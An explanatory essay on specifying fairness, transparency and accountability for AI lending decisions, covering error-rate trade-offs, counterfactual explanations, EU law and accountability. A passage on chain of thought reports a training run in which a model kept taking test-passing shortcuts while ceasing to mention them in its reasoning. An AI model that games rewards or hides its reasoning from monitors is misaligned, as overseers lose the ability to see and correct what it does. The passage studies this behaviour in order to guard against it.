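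The team could try to close the gap by moving the cut-offs. Say the bank earns €1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses €3,000 on a default. It breaks even at a risk of 25% and refuses anyone above that. To reduce wrongful refusals in group A, it has to lend to some of the people it has been refusing. If the 80 least risky of them each have a 30% chance of default, 56 will repay and 24 will not. Wrongful refusals fall to 44 of 800 (5.5%), about the same as in group B. The bank loses €16,000 on these loans, and 24 more people have a default on their records. It also refuses people in group B who are as risky as people it accepts in group A. The other error rate is still unequal, since the bank now lends to 62% of group A's defaulters and only 50% of group B's.

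The bank could instead raise the rate in group B. Refusing 80 more people there, each with a 20% risk, would turn away 64 who would have repaid. The rates would then be nearly equal, at 12.5% in group A and 12.7% in group B. The bank would give up €16,000, and nobody in group A would be better off.

Better information about group A would avoid these harms. If records better distinguished the people in group A who would default from those who would repay, the bank might catch the same 100 defaulters while wrongly refusing only 44 people. Both error rates would then be equal or nearly equal across the two groups. But 69% of the people flagged in group A would default, compared with 50% in group B, so predictive parity would no longer hold.

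### Is the gap itself unfair?

All this matters only if unequal error rates are a kind of unfairness. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that they are not, using an example about marking papers.

A course has two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. The marker makes mistakes, but in both sections 80% of the papers she gives a B deserve it. She gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2. Filbert, who wrote one of the misjudged papers in Section 2, says he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section.

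Long thinks Filbert may complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to Section 2. The same marker would have applied the same rubric to his paper whichever section he was in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints, and Filbert's is only non-comparative. A creditworthy applicant from group A whom the bank refuses is in a similar position.

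Long argues that fairness depends on where the decision-maker sets the cut-off, because the cut-off reflects how much weight they give to each kind of error. If errors do similar harm in every group, the cut-off should be the same for everyone. Calibration is then necessary, because miscalibrated scores hide differences in cut-offs. If a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with that score would detain black defendants on weaker grounds. If errors hurt one group more, different cut-offs may be right. For example, a bank's refusal might leave people from group A with only a payday lender, while people from group B could try another bank.

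Equalising false positive rates moves the cut-offs because base rates differ, and Long shows that this can have odd results. In Long's example, a programme gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalise false positive rates, it would have to require a higher score from black defendants before helping them.

The argument is strong against making equal error rates a target but, as Long recognises, weaker as a defence of any particular model. COMPAS can be checked only against arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Loan defaults raise a similar problem. If group A defaults more often partly because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, a calibrated score will accurately reflect their higher risk and so pass the disadvantage on.

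Calibration also permits some crude models. A bank could score all applicants by their group's average default rate, say 20% for group A and 10% for group B. These scores would be calibrated, but with a cut-off of 15% the bank would refuse everyone in group A. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes a stricter criterion, multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated in a very large collection of subgroups as well. If members of group A with steady jobs and no missed payments were one of these subgroups, their scores would have to match that subgroup's default rate.

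### Coins, films and prisoners

The philosopher Brian Hedden offered a more general argument, which *People are not coins* (2022) describes in order to answer it. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor reads out the label. It is hard to imagine a fairer predictor. Hedden then divides the people between two rooms, with labels close to 0 or 1 in one room and close to 0.5 in the other, but the same average in both. This predictor violates every statistical criterion he examined except calibration, ten of the eleven, so he concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

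Two groups can have unequal error rates even when their base rates are equal, because people in one group may be harder to predict. In a made-up example, each person in two rooms has a coin labelled with its probability of landing heads. In the first room, half of the coins are labelled 0.9 and half 0.1. In the second, half are labelled 0.6 and half 0.4. The base rate of heads is therefore 50% in both rooms. If a predictor flags everyone whose label is above 0.5, it flags 10% of the people whose coins land tails in the first room and 40% in the second.

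*People are not coins* replies in its subtitle that "morally distinct types of predictions necessitate different fairness constraints". Coins and borrowers do differ. A coin's label gives its true chance of landing heads, and nobody is to blame for it. A bank can only estimate a borrower's true chance of default from the data it chose to buy, and it may have chosen data that describe group B in more detail. Hedden's case shows that a gap in error rates does not prove unfairness, but the gap could still be a good reason to look for it.

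Whether fairness requires calibration depends on how the predictions are used. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which they say normally involves making one social group worse off than another.

In one example, Ann and Bob use a film recommender whose score is supposed to give the chance that they will enjoy a film. Each watches a film whenever its score is above 50%. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob sits through films he dislikes and misses others he would have enjoyed. Fairness here requires calibration, and equal error rates would not fix the problem. Men's bad recommendations might be films they have a 10% chance of enjoying, while women's have a 40% chance, so men would lose more from the same number of errors.

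In the other case, a judge uses labels of high or low risk to decide who gets parole. The labels are not calibrated between men and women, but their error rates are equal. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner the judge keeps in prison who would not have reoffended. Men and women who would not have reoffended then suffer equally on average, so there is no discrimination, and fairness does not require calibration here.

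The parole result depends on averaging the harm over prisoners who would not reoffend, an assumption that Long would reject. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging it over all men and all women could give unequal figures. But they have shown that a single definition of unfairness can support different criteria in different uses. The bank may have both uses. If it offers an online tool that lets people check their chances before applying, those people are in Bob's position and need calibrated scores.

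### Calibrating the scores and equalising the decisions

The impossibility results apply calibration and equal error rates to the same output. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) instead require calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions based on them. They show that both criteria can often be met with a single cut-off for everyone.

The loan example shows how. Suppose the bank keeps the adjusted decisions for group A, refusing 120 people, of whom 76 would default. For group B, it deliberately makes less accurate decisions, refusing 88 people, of whom 38 would default. In both groups, the bank now catches 38% of defaulters and wrongly refuses about 5.5% of repayers. It then replaces the detailed scores with two per group. In group A, the 120 refused people get a score of 63% and everybody else gets 14%. In group B, the 88 refused people get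 43% and everybody else gets 7%. The scores are calibrated because they are the true default rates of these four sets of people, and a cut-off of 25% produces the intended decisions.

The method works by withholding information from the lender. A lender who could see the original scores would want to sort the applicants differently, so the method suits an outside agency that supplies scores better than a bank that builds its own model. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equalizing error rates generally makes decisions less accurate than they could be. They also show that the method is not always feasible, but that richer data make it feasible more often. In their test on COMPAS, it removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. In their test on loan applicants with different levels of education, it gave the lender more profit and creditworthy applicants more loans than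 simply leaving out sensitive features did. This is a good argument against leaving out data, but it does not answer Long, who would still ask why the bank should treat people of equal risk differently.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Lawyers had to specify fairness before computer scientists did. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A bank risks such a claim if it sets a stricter lending cut-off for women. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, without adequate justification. If a bank scores applicants by postcode and so refuses far more people from one ethnic group, it risks a disparate impact claim even if nobody intended that result.

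The first of these conceptions is close to treating like individuals alike, with some characteristics declared irrelevant. The second concerns results and usually starts from selection rates. US employment guidelines use a four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The model in the loan example approves 80% of group A and 90% of group B, a ratio of 0.89, so it would pass if a lender applied this rule, but it fails the five-point test.

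Chouldechova uses "disparate impact" more broadly, for any policy with an unintended and disproportionate effect on a group, and links it to error rates. If a high-risk label always added 12 months to a sentence, then on the COMPAS figures, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months longer than white defendants who would not have. She adds that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

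The two conceptions can conflict. Separate cut-offs can reduce disparate impact, but only by treating people differently according to their group. If women default less often than men with the same financial history, a model that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. The statistician Sharad Goel, in a talk abstract posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, warns that banning the use of group membership can harm the groups the ban is meant to protect, and that requiring equal error rates can too. He prefers to treat people of similar risk similarly. Which conception a lender must follow depends on the country and the date, and US federal policy on disparate impact has changed.

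### Testing what language models say

The criteria so far need a prediction about a person and an outcome to compare it with. When a language model answers customers' questions, there is often neither, so researchers test it with standard sets of questions called benchmarks. On most of these, a model scores higher if it gives the same answer whichever group the question mentions.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to treat groups differently. A bank's assistant should quote men and women the same interest rate, but it should also tell customers when a public loan scheme is open only to businesses owned by women. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier benchmarks and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

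They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Half of the questions call for distinguishing between groups, and the other half call for treating them the same. Four benchmarks are about facts, such as when US law lets an employer consider religion. The other four are about values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Difference awareness is the share of correct answers on questions that call for a distinction. Contextual awareness falls when a model also draws distinctions where it should not.

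Of the ten models tested in late 2024, the two that did best on older benchmarks scored 0.95 or more there but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually made its results worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

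The value questions need more caution. One is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and the benchmark scores "yes" as correct. Many people would disagree without ignoring any facts. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to pick the benchmarks whose values they share, so a high score means agreement with one conception of fairness.

The scores are also unstable. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models questions from these benchmarks and from an older one called BBQ. They changed only the format, such as whether the options had letters, numbers or bullets, and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. They ran each of the 22 resulting versions five times. For a typical model and topic, format explained 55% to 61% of the variation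 in BBQ scores, 85% in contextual awareness and 90% in difference awareness. Across formats, models moved from the top of the rankings to the bottom, and some appeared biased in opposite directions.

One model's bias score on physical appearance was 57 times larger in one format than in another. This is less alarming than it looks, because the scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the ratio is large because the second score is so close to zero. The changes in ranking are more worrying for a bank that wants to choose a supplier by its fairness score. A specification that names a benchmark and a pass mark, but not the format, does not give consistent results even across two versions of the same question.

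Tang and colleagues prefer to test models in conversation, so they had pairs of agents discuss the questions and recorded how often each gave way when they disagreed. In 8 million transcripts, some models gave way less often when told they were Black, older or female than when told they were white, young or male. Several of these patterns recurred across three benchmarks, which makes them better evidence than a single score. But this method also assumes a definition of fairness, the absence of disparate treatment wherever identity is irrelevant.

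By October 2026 there was a different explanation for the poor results on difference awareness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment before answering it. On the four value benchmarks, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. In six of the seven models they could examine internally, the neurons associated with equal treatment were more active by default in over 70% of scenarios.

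This is reasonable evidence that the models partly have the ability, but weaker evidence that the method teaches judgment. Some models may have exchanged one habit for another. Half of the questions call for different treatment, but one model decided that nearly all of them do, and nine of the ten models were badly unbalanced on average. On two benchmarks, giving models the wrong decision in the first step worked about as well as giving them the right one.

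### Testing what agents do

A bank probably cares more about a model's decisions than about its answers to quiz questions. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote fictional profiles and changed only the name, to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models made 7,909 decisions under instructions that ranged from deciding at once to simulating a panel discussion.

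The name had a consistent effect in four of 34 combinations of model, field and instruction, all in hiring. The effect was small, with the average scores of the highest and lowest groups 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. Names suggesting white men scored lowest, the reverse of the effect that studies using names usually look for. Lending showed no consistent effect, but that test covered only two models and 12 profiles, so it could easily have missed a small one.

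In an earlier draft of the study, Morla and colleagues reported substantial disparity because the spread of scores across six groups was 2.4 times as large as the difference between two runs on the same profile. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are normally further apart than two random numbers are. They calculated that the ratio would be about 2.25 even without discrimination. A regulator that had set a limit on the uncorrected ratio would have penalised models for a gap that the test produces even when there is no discrimination.

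Changing only the name is a good test for disparate treatment. It cannot detect disparate impact, because it holds fixed income, postcode and credit history, which differ between groups of real applicants. It cannot measure error rates either, because fictional borrowers never repay or default. The "agents" were also limited, since each decision was a single call to a model with no tools. A bank that bought a lending agent would still need to check the agent's decisions against whether real borrowers repaid.

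### A choice for each use

The impossibility results rule out specifications that promise both calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect. A bank, for example, could not keep that promise. It can still choose a criterion for a particular use and explain why, and the philosophical replies offer some reasons for preferring one criterion to another.

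For loan decisions, I think the case for calibrated scores and a single cut-off is stronger than the case for equal error rates, so long as wrongful refusals do similar harm in each group. Moving the cut-offs to equalise error rates means either refusing more people who would repay or lending to more people who will default. The case is weaker if the default records reflect earlier discrimination, because the scores are then accurate about an unjust situation. A programme meant to bring credit to a neighbourhood that banks have long avoided might reasonably use selection rates as its criterion instead.

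The gap in error rates is still worth measuring, since it may show that the bank knows too little about one group. The bank could keep its five-point figure but change what happens when the gap exceeds it:

> The risk team must check every three months that scores are calibrated in each group and in the larger subgroups. If the share of creditworthy applicants who are refused differs by more than five percentage points between groups, the team must look for data that would reduce the higher share, and publish what it finds within six months. It must not close the gap by refusing more creditworthy people.

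This version also works better in a recession. If group A's default rate rose from 20% to 25% and the model performed as before, the equation gives a rise in wrongful refusals from 12.5% to 16.7%. Under the original rule, that rise would count as a fault in the model, while the new rule requires the team to find out what happened. The consumer group may still object that six months is a long time for creditworthy people to go without loans, and the bank would have to answer that.

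## Specifying transparency: what must be shown, to whom and for what purpose

The bank's revised fairness rule requires the risk team to publish what it finds about gaps in refusals between groups. Regulators and campaigners could use such a report, but a woman who wants to know why the bank refused her a loan could not. She and the regulator would both say they want transparency, but a document that satisfies one of them may be useless to the other.

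### Four kinds of transparency

People use the word for at least four things, which differ in audience and purpose and so need different checks.

| What people learn | Main audience | Purpose | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| That an AI system is in use | Applicants | To know that there is something to question | Ask a sample of applicants whether they knew |
| How someone built and tested it | Regulators, auditors, business customers | To judge whether it suits a particular use | See whether an outside team can reproduce the reported results |
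| Why it led to one decision | The person affected | To correct, contest or plan | Re-run the model with the changes the explanation mentions |
| How the model works inside | Developers and researchers | To predict what it will do in untested cases | Alter the relevant part and see whether the output changes as predicted |

Notice is the easiest form of transparency to provide. Before people apply, the bank would tell them that a computer model helps to decide and that they can ask a member of staff to review the decision. A sentence on page 20 of the terms and conditions might satisfy a lawyer, but most applicants would never see it, so the bank should ask applicants what they knew, as well as checking that the notice is on the form.

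For documentation, the bank would keep a file that records which past loans the model learned from, how default is defined (90 days without payment), what the model is meant for (personal loans, not credit cards), and how its error rates differ between groups. A common format is the model card, which was introduced in a 2019 paper and which Google compares to "nutrition labels". Model cards can be published late or contain little information. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google published the model's card weeks after releasing the model, and that an expert on AI governance called the card "meager". The bank's requirement should therefore list what the file must contain and forbid anyone to use the model until the file is complete.

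Explaining a decision means writing to the applicant about her own case. Understanding the model's inner workings is easy if the model is a short formula that analysts can read, but it can be very hard if the model is a neural network with billions of internal numbers. Researchers then look for parts of the network whose activity correlates with a concept, such as the neurons that Zhang and colleagues associated with equal treatment, and alter that activity to see what changes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should instead use models simple enough to read, since an explanation added afterwards can misdescribe the model. That is good advice for a bank with a few dozen well-understood inputs, but it is harder to follow if the model has to read free text.

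### One refusal, several true explanations

Even a model that anyone can read leaves a choice about how to explain its decisions. Suppose the bank estimates an applicant's risk of default, in per cent, like this:

risk = 29 + 2 × debt − income + 5 × missed payments

Debt and yearly income are in thousands of euros, and missed payments are those of the past year. The woman owes €12,000, earns €30,000 and missed two payments, so her estimated risk is 29 + 24 − 30 + 10 = 33%. The bank refuses anyone above 25%.

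A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision. For example, a bank that refused a loan might tell the applicant that it would have granted the loan if their debt had been €8,000 instead of €12,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017, partly because a company can give one without revealing its whole model. Several other counterfactual explanations of the same refusal would also be true.

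| | Debt | Income | Missed payments | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her application | €12,000 | €30,000 | 2 | 33% | Refused |
| Less debt | €8,000 | €30,000 | 2 | 25% | Granted |
| Higher income | €12,000 | €38,000 | 2 | 25% | Granted |
| No missed payments | €12,000 | €30,000 | 0 | 23% | Granted |
| Slightly less debt, one missed payment | €10,500 | €30,000 | 1 | 25% | Granted |

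If the applicant wants to apply for a loan again next year, the explanation about debt helps most, because she can pay some of it off. If the two missed payments are someone else's, she needs to know about them so she can have the record corrected and get the loan now. She may learn nothing from the explanation about income except that she earns too little.

The bank may have its own reasons to prefer some explanations over others. Suppose that 9 of the 29 points in the formula come from her postcode, and that applicants across the river start from 20. Then she would also have got the loan if she had lived across the river, with a risk of 24%. A bank that doesn't want to discuss postcodes could send her the sentence about debt instead, which is also true.

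Other methods divide up the responsibility for a score instead of looking for changes. The best known, Shapley values, comes from game theory and assigns each input a share of the difference between her risk and that of a chosen comparison. Her risk is 20 points higher than that of an average borrower who owes €9,000, earns €34,000, has missed no payments and has a risk of 13%. Missed payments account for 10 of those points, debt for 6 and income for 4. If she is instead compared with someone the bank only just accepted, who owes €6,000, earns €26,000 and also missed two payments, debt adds 12 points, income takes off 4 and missed payments make no difference. Changing the comparison therefore removes what was the main reason for her higher risk, although the formula and her data stay the same.

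For complicated models, analysts sometimes fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant and explain that formula instead. The explanation then also depends on how wide a range of similar cases they fit the formula to, and it may misdescribe the model.

This problem is milder than the one with fairness. Calibration and equal error rates usually can't both be satisfied, but true explanations are compatible, so the bank can give several if the letter has room. Still, a bank instructed to "explain the decision" can't expect all its analysts to write the same letter.

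### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act assigns different kinds of transparency to different audiences. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. It also says explanation matters because, when nobody can find out why a system made a decision, it is difficult to tell whether the decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

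Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the bank, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances in which it could create risks, arrangements for human oversight and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The article does not directly entitle an applicant to any of this information.

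Article 50 is mainly about notice. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires labels on some AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. Article 50 would cover the bank's chat assistant but not a loan model behind the application form, because applicants never interact with that model. Article 26 covers such models by requiring organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

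Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask the organisation that made a decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It can matter to a bank whose loan officers make the final decision, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing. The EU has since changed when some of the Act's duties start to apply.

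None of these articles requires anyone to understand the model's inner workings, though a provider would struggle to comply with Article 13 if nobody could interpret the output. The articles also use words such as "sufficiently", "clear", "meaningful" and "main", whose meaning somebody still has to specify.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Judges have done this for a similar phrase in the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested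 very good credit, so the explanation did not fit the decision.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, and a court in Vienna later had to decide what enforcing that ruling would involve. The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

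The Court of Justice first found that the wording varied between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese texts refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information, while the English "meaningful" can suggest that the information is either easy to understand or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then concluded that the purpose of the information was to enable people to give their point of view and contest the decision.

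The judges derived from this "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges added that a national court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is a counterfactual explanation.

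The ruling makes a vague phrase much more definite by specifying the audience and the purpose. The expert's list would have suited an auditor better than a customer. But the judges did not decide how many counterfactuals a company must give, or which ones. The bank's sentence about debt is probably not enough, because the judges also required that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the bank used her postcode.

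CK also needed a way to check whether the explanation was true. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A regulator can therefore examine a formula that the applicant could not understand. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

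*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the same Court's 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, continue or end a contract. When a bank relies on a bought score in this way, both the bank and the agency have duties to the applicant.

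With the ruling in mind, the bank could write:

> Within five working days of refusing a loan, the bank must send the applicant the personal data the model used, each change that alone would have led to approval, and the name of someone who can correct the data or review the decision. The list of changes must include those the applicant cannot make, such as a different postcode. Staff must confirm each change by re-running the model. If the applicant makes one of the changes within three months, and nothing else has become worse, the bank must grant the loan.

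The last sentence is included because a counterfactual describes the model on the day of the decision. Without it, the woman could spend two months paying off €4,000 and then find that the bank had replaced the model. The rule works for a model with four inputs, but with 400 the list might not be concise, and the bank would again have to decide what to leave out.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

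The bank's chat assistant may also depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. To judge that model, the bank has to rely on what the developer discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving a point for each item that a company disclosed adequately. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as data, labour and energy; 30 concern the model and its release, including how the company tested it for risks; and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

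| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' searches for 6 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 for transparency in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects this has. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Without that information, a bank can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

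The averages from the three editions are not directly comparable because the researchers revised the indicators for the first time in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes. The rise in 2024 came largely from asking companies to submit reports, which let them publish things they had not disclosed before. Some of the sharp decline in 2025 is still real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 while Amazon's fell by only two points, so the new criteria probably don't explain all of Meta's drop.

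The most practical finding for the bank is that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that four such companies averaged around five times as many points as the other nine on the resources used to build a model. Their customers may be demanding the information, or the companies may have less to hide. But the index gives points for disclosure, so a company can earn one by publishing a bad policy on deleting customers' data. Very little of what the index measures would help the woman whom the bank refused.

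### Seeing and governing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a broader case against relying on disclosure in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that the ideal of transparency assumes that people who can see inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can hold someone to account. Both steps can fail. Code may mean nothing to the people who read it, and even its authors may not be able to predict what it will do. A company can bury the important document among thousands of others. A system can change after it is inspected. People who understand what a system does to them may still have no power to stop it.

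Suppose the bank publishes its formula. The woman can now see that her postcode adds nine points to her risk, but this doesn't help her get a loan if no other bank will lend to her and no regulator objects. Disclosure may even make things worse by making it her job to complain. Ananny and Crawford want people to examine the staff, institutions and data around a model as well as its inner workings. They would keep transparency, but they deny that it is enough for accountability.

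One reply is that disclosure is still necessary. CK could show that the agency's account contradicted its decision only because she had received that account. Another reply is that most people benefit from disclosure indirectly. Hardly anyone reads a company's financial accounts, but the company knows that investors and journalists do.

The COMPAS dispute supports both sides. ProPublica's reporters never had the tool's formula, but by comparing scores with later arrests, they learned more about how it affected defendants than they would have from the formula. This is evidence for looking beyond the model, but also for transparency about outcomes. It suggests that the bank should give researchers access to data on its refusals and defaults before it considers publishing its code.

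The Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly answers the objection about power, because the judges tied the explanation to a right to contest the decision. But that right is worth little if the employee who hears the complaint cannot change the result. Publicity alone also seems weak in the case of the index, where anyone can see Meta's low score. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics they measure, and suggest that governments consider intervening.

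### When developers penalise openness

Reasoning models seem to offer transparency by default because they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), this text has been very useful to safety researchers, who can read it for signs of trouble, but it is not always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Training can make it less faithful.

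Developers often train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and the model may learn shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) of Google describe a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

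Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The 61% is a fall in how often words related to shortcuts appeared, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring only the words would have concluded that the model was becoming much more honest.

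This was a small run that did not produce a model for release, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and giving them up would have reduced its rewards. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

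If a bank's managers mark down loan officers whose notes mention an applicant's neighbourhood, the officers may stop mentioning it but still take it into account. Similarly, if the bank trains a lending agent to write reasons that its compliance department likes, the agent may change its reasons without changing its decisions. To check for this, the risk team could take 1,000 old applications, change only the postcode, and count the cases where the decision changes but the written reasons don't mention where the applicant lives. The bank should keep this test out of the agent's training, or the agent may learn to pass it too.

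## Specifying accountability: who answers to whom, and with what consequences

Suppose the risk team runs its postcode test and finds that the lending agent often decides differently for people who live across the river, although its written reasons never mention where they live. The team has found a fault, but nobody has to act on it yet. What happens next depends on who must explain the fault, who can question the explanation, and what those questioning it can do if it is a bad one.

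### An actor, a forum and consequences

People mostly use "accountable" as a compliment. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens calls accountability one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against" and notes that people often use the word to mean transparency, fairness, efficiency or integrity. He thinks accountability in this broad sense is essentially contested, because people have no common standard for accountable behaviour. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg counted well over 100 usages and subtypes of the term.

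He therefore proposes a narrower definition that people can check. Accountability is a relationship in which an actor, such as a bank, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a brochure about its ethics does not by itself make a bank accountable in this sense, because the bank chose what to say and no particular forum can question it.

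Bovens holds that an actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, even if it never does. Otherwise, it is merely supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who can't punish anyone may still get results by reporting to a parliament that can.

Lindberg objects that this definition renames an old idea and blurs the difference between accountability and other limits on power. But one advantage of the definition for lending is that the forum need not be the party that gave the actor its power. A refused applicant gave the bank no power, yet she has the most reason to demand an explanation.

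The definition works well as a form to fill in. For the loan model, the main entries might be these:

| Who answers | To whom | For what | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | A refused applicant | The refusal and the data behind it | A new decision, or a complaint to an ombudsman or court |
| The bank | The financial regulator | How it tests and uses the model | A fine, or an order to stop using the model |
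| The model supplier | The bank | How it built the model and which faults it knew about | Lost fees or a cancelled contract |
| The regulator | Parliament and the courts | Which banks it inspected and what it did about them | A change of leadership, or a court order |

In the table, the supplier never answers to the applicant. The people who know most about the model don't deal with the person it affects, so she depends on the bank to get information from them. If the bank signed a contract that lets the supplier keep its training data secret, the bank may owe her an explanation that it can't give.

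### Blame, compensation and logs

Accountability is easily confused with three related ideas. The first is moral responsibility, which is about who deserves praise or blame. An analyst who knowingly hides a flaw in a model deserves blame even if nobody ever questions her, whereas a chief executive may have to answer for a flaw she had no way of knowing about.

Legal liability is a duty to compensate for a loss or face a legal penalty. It is one possible consequence of being held to account, but it can also replace an explanation. For example, a bank can settle a claim, let its insurer pay, and never tell the applicant what went wrong.

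Record-keeping provides the evidence for accountability. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a full record for an AI agent, which would trace the source data through each inference, decision and action to the effects, and note whenever one agent hands work to another. The bank could hardly investigate the postcode fault without something like this. But a forum can't use a log to hold anyone to account unless it has the right to read it, and a detailed log can threaten applicants' privacy.

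### Four barriers and a gap

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to finding anyone who will answer for harm done by software. Her main case was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, some of whom died. The causes included software errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing, and a manufacturer that was slow to believe reports of the overdoses.

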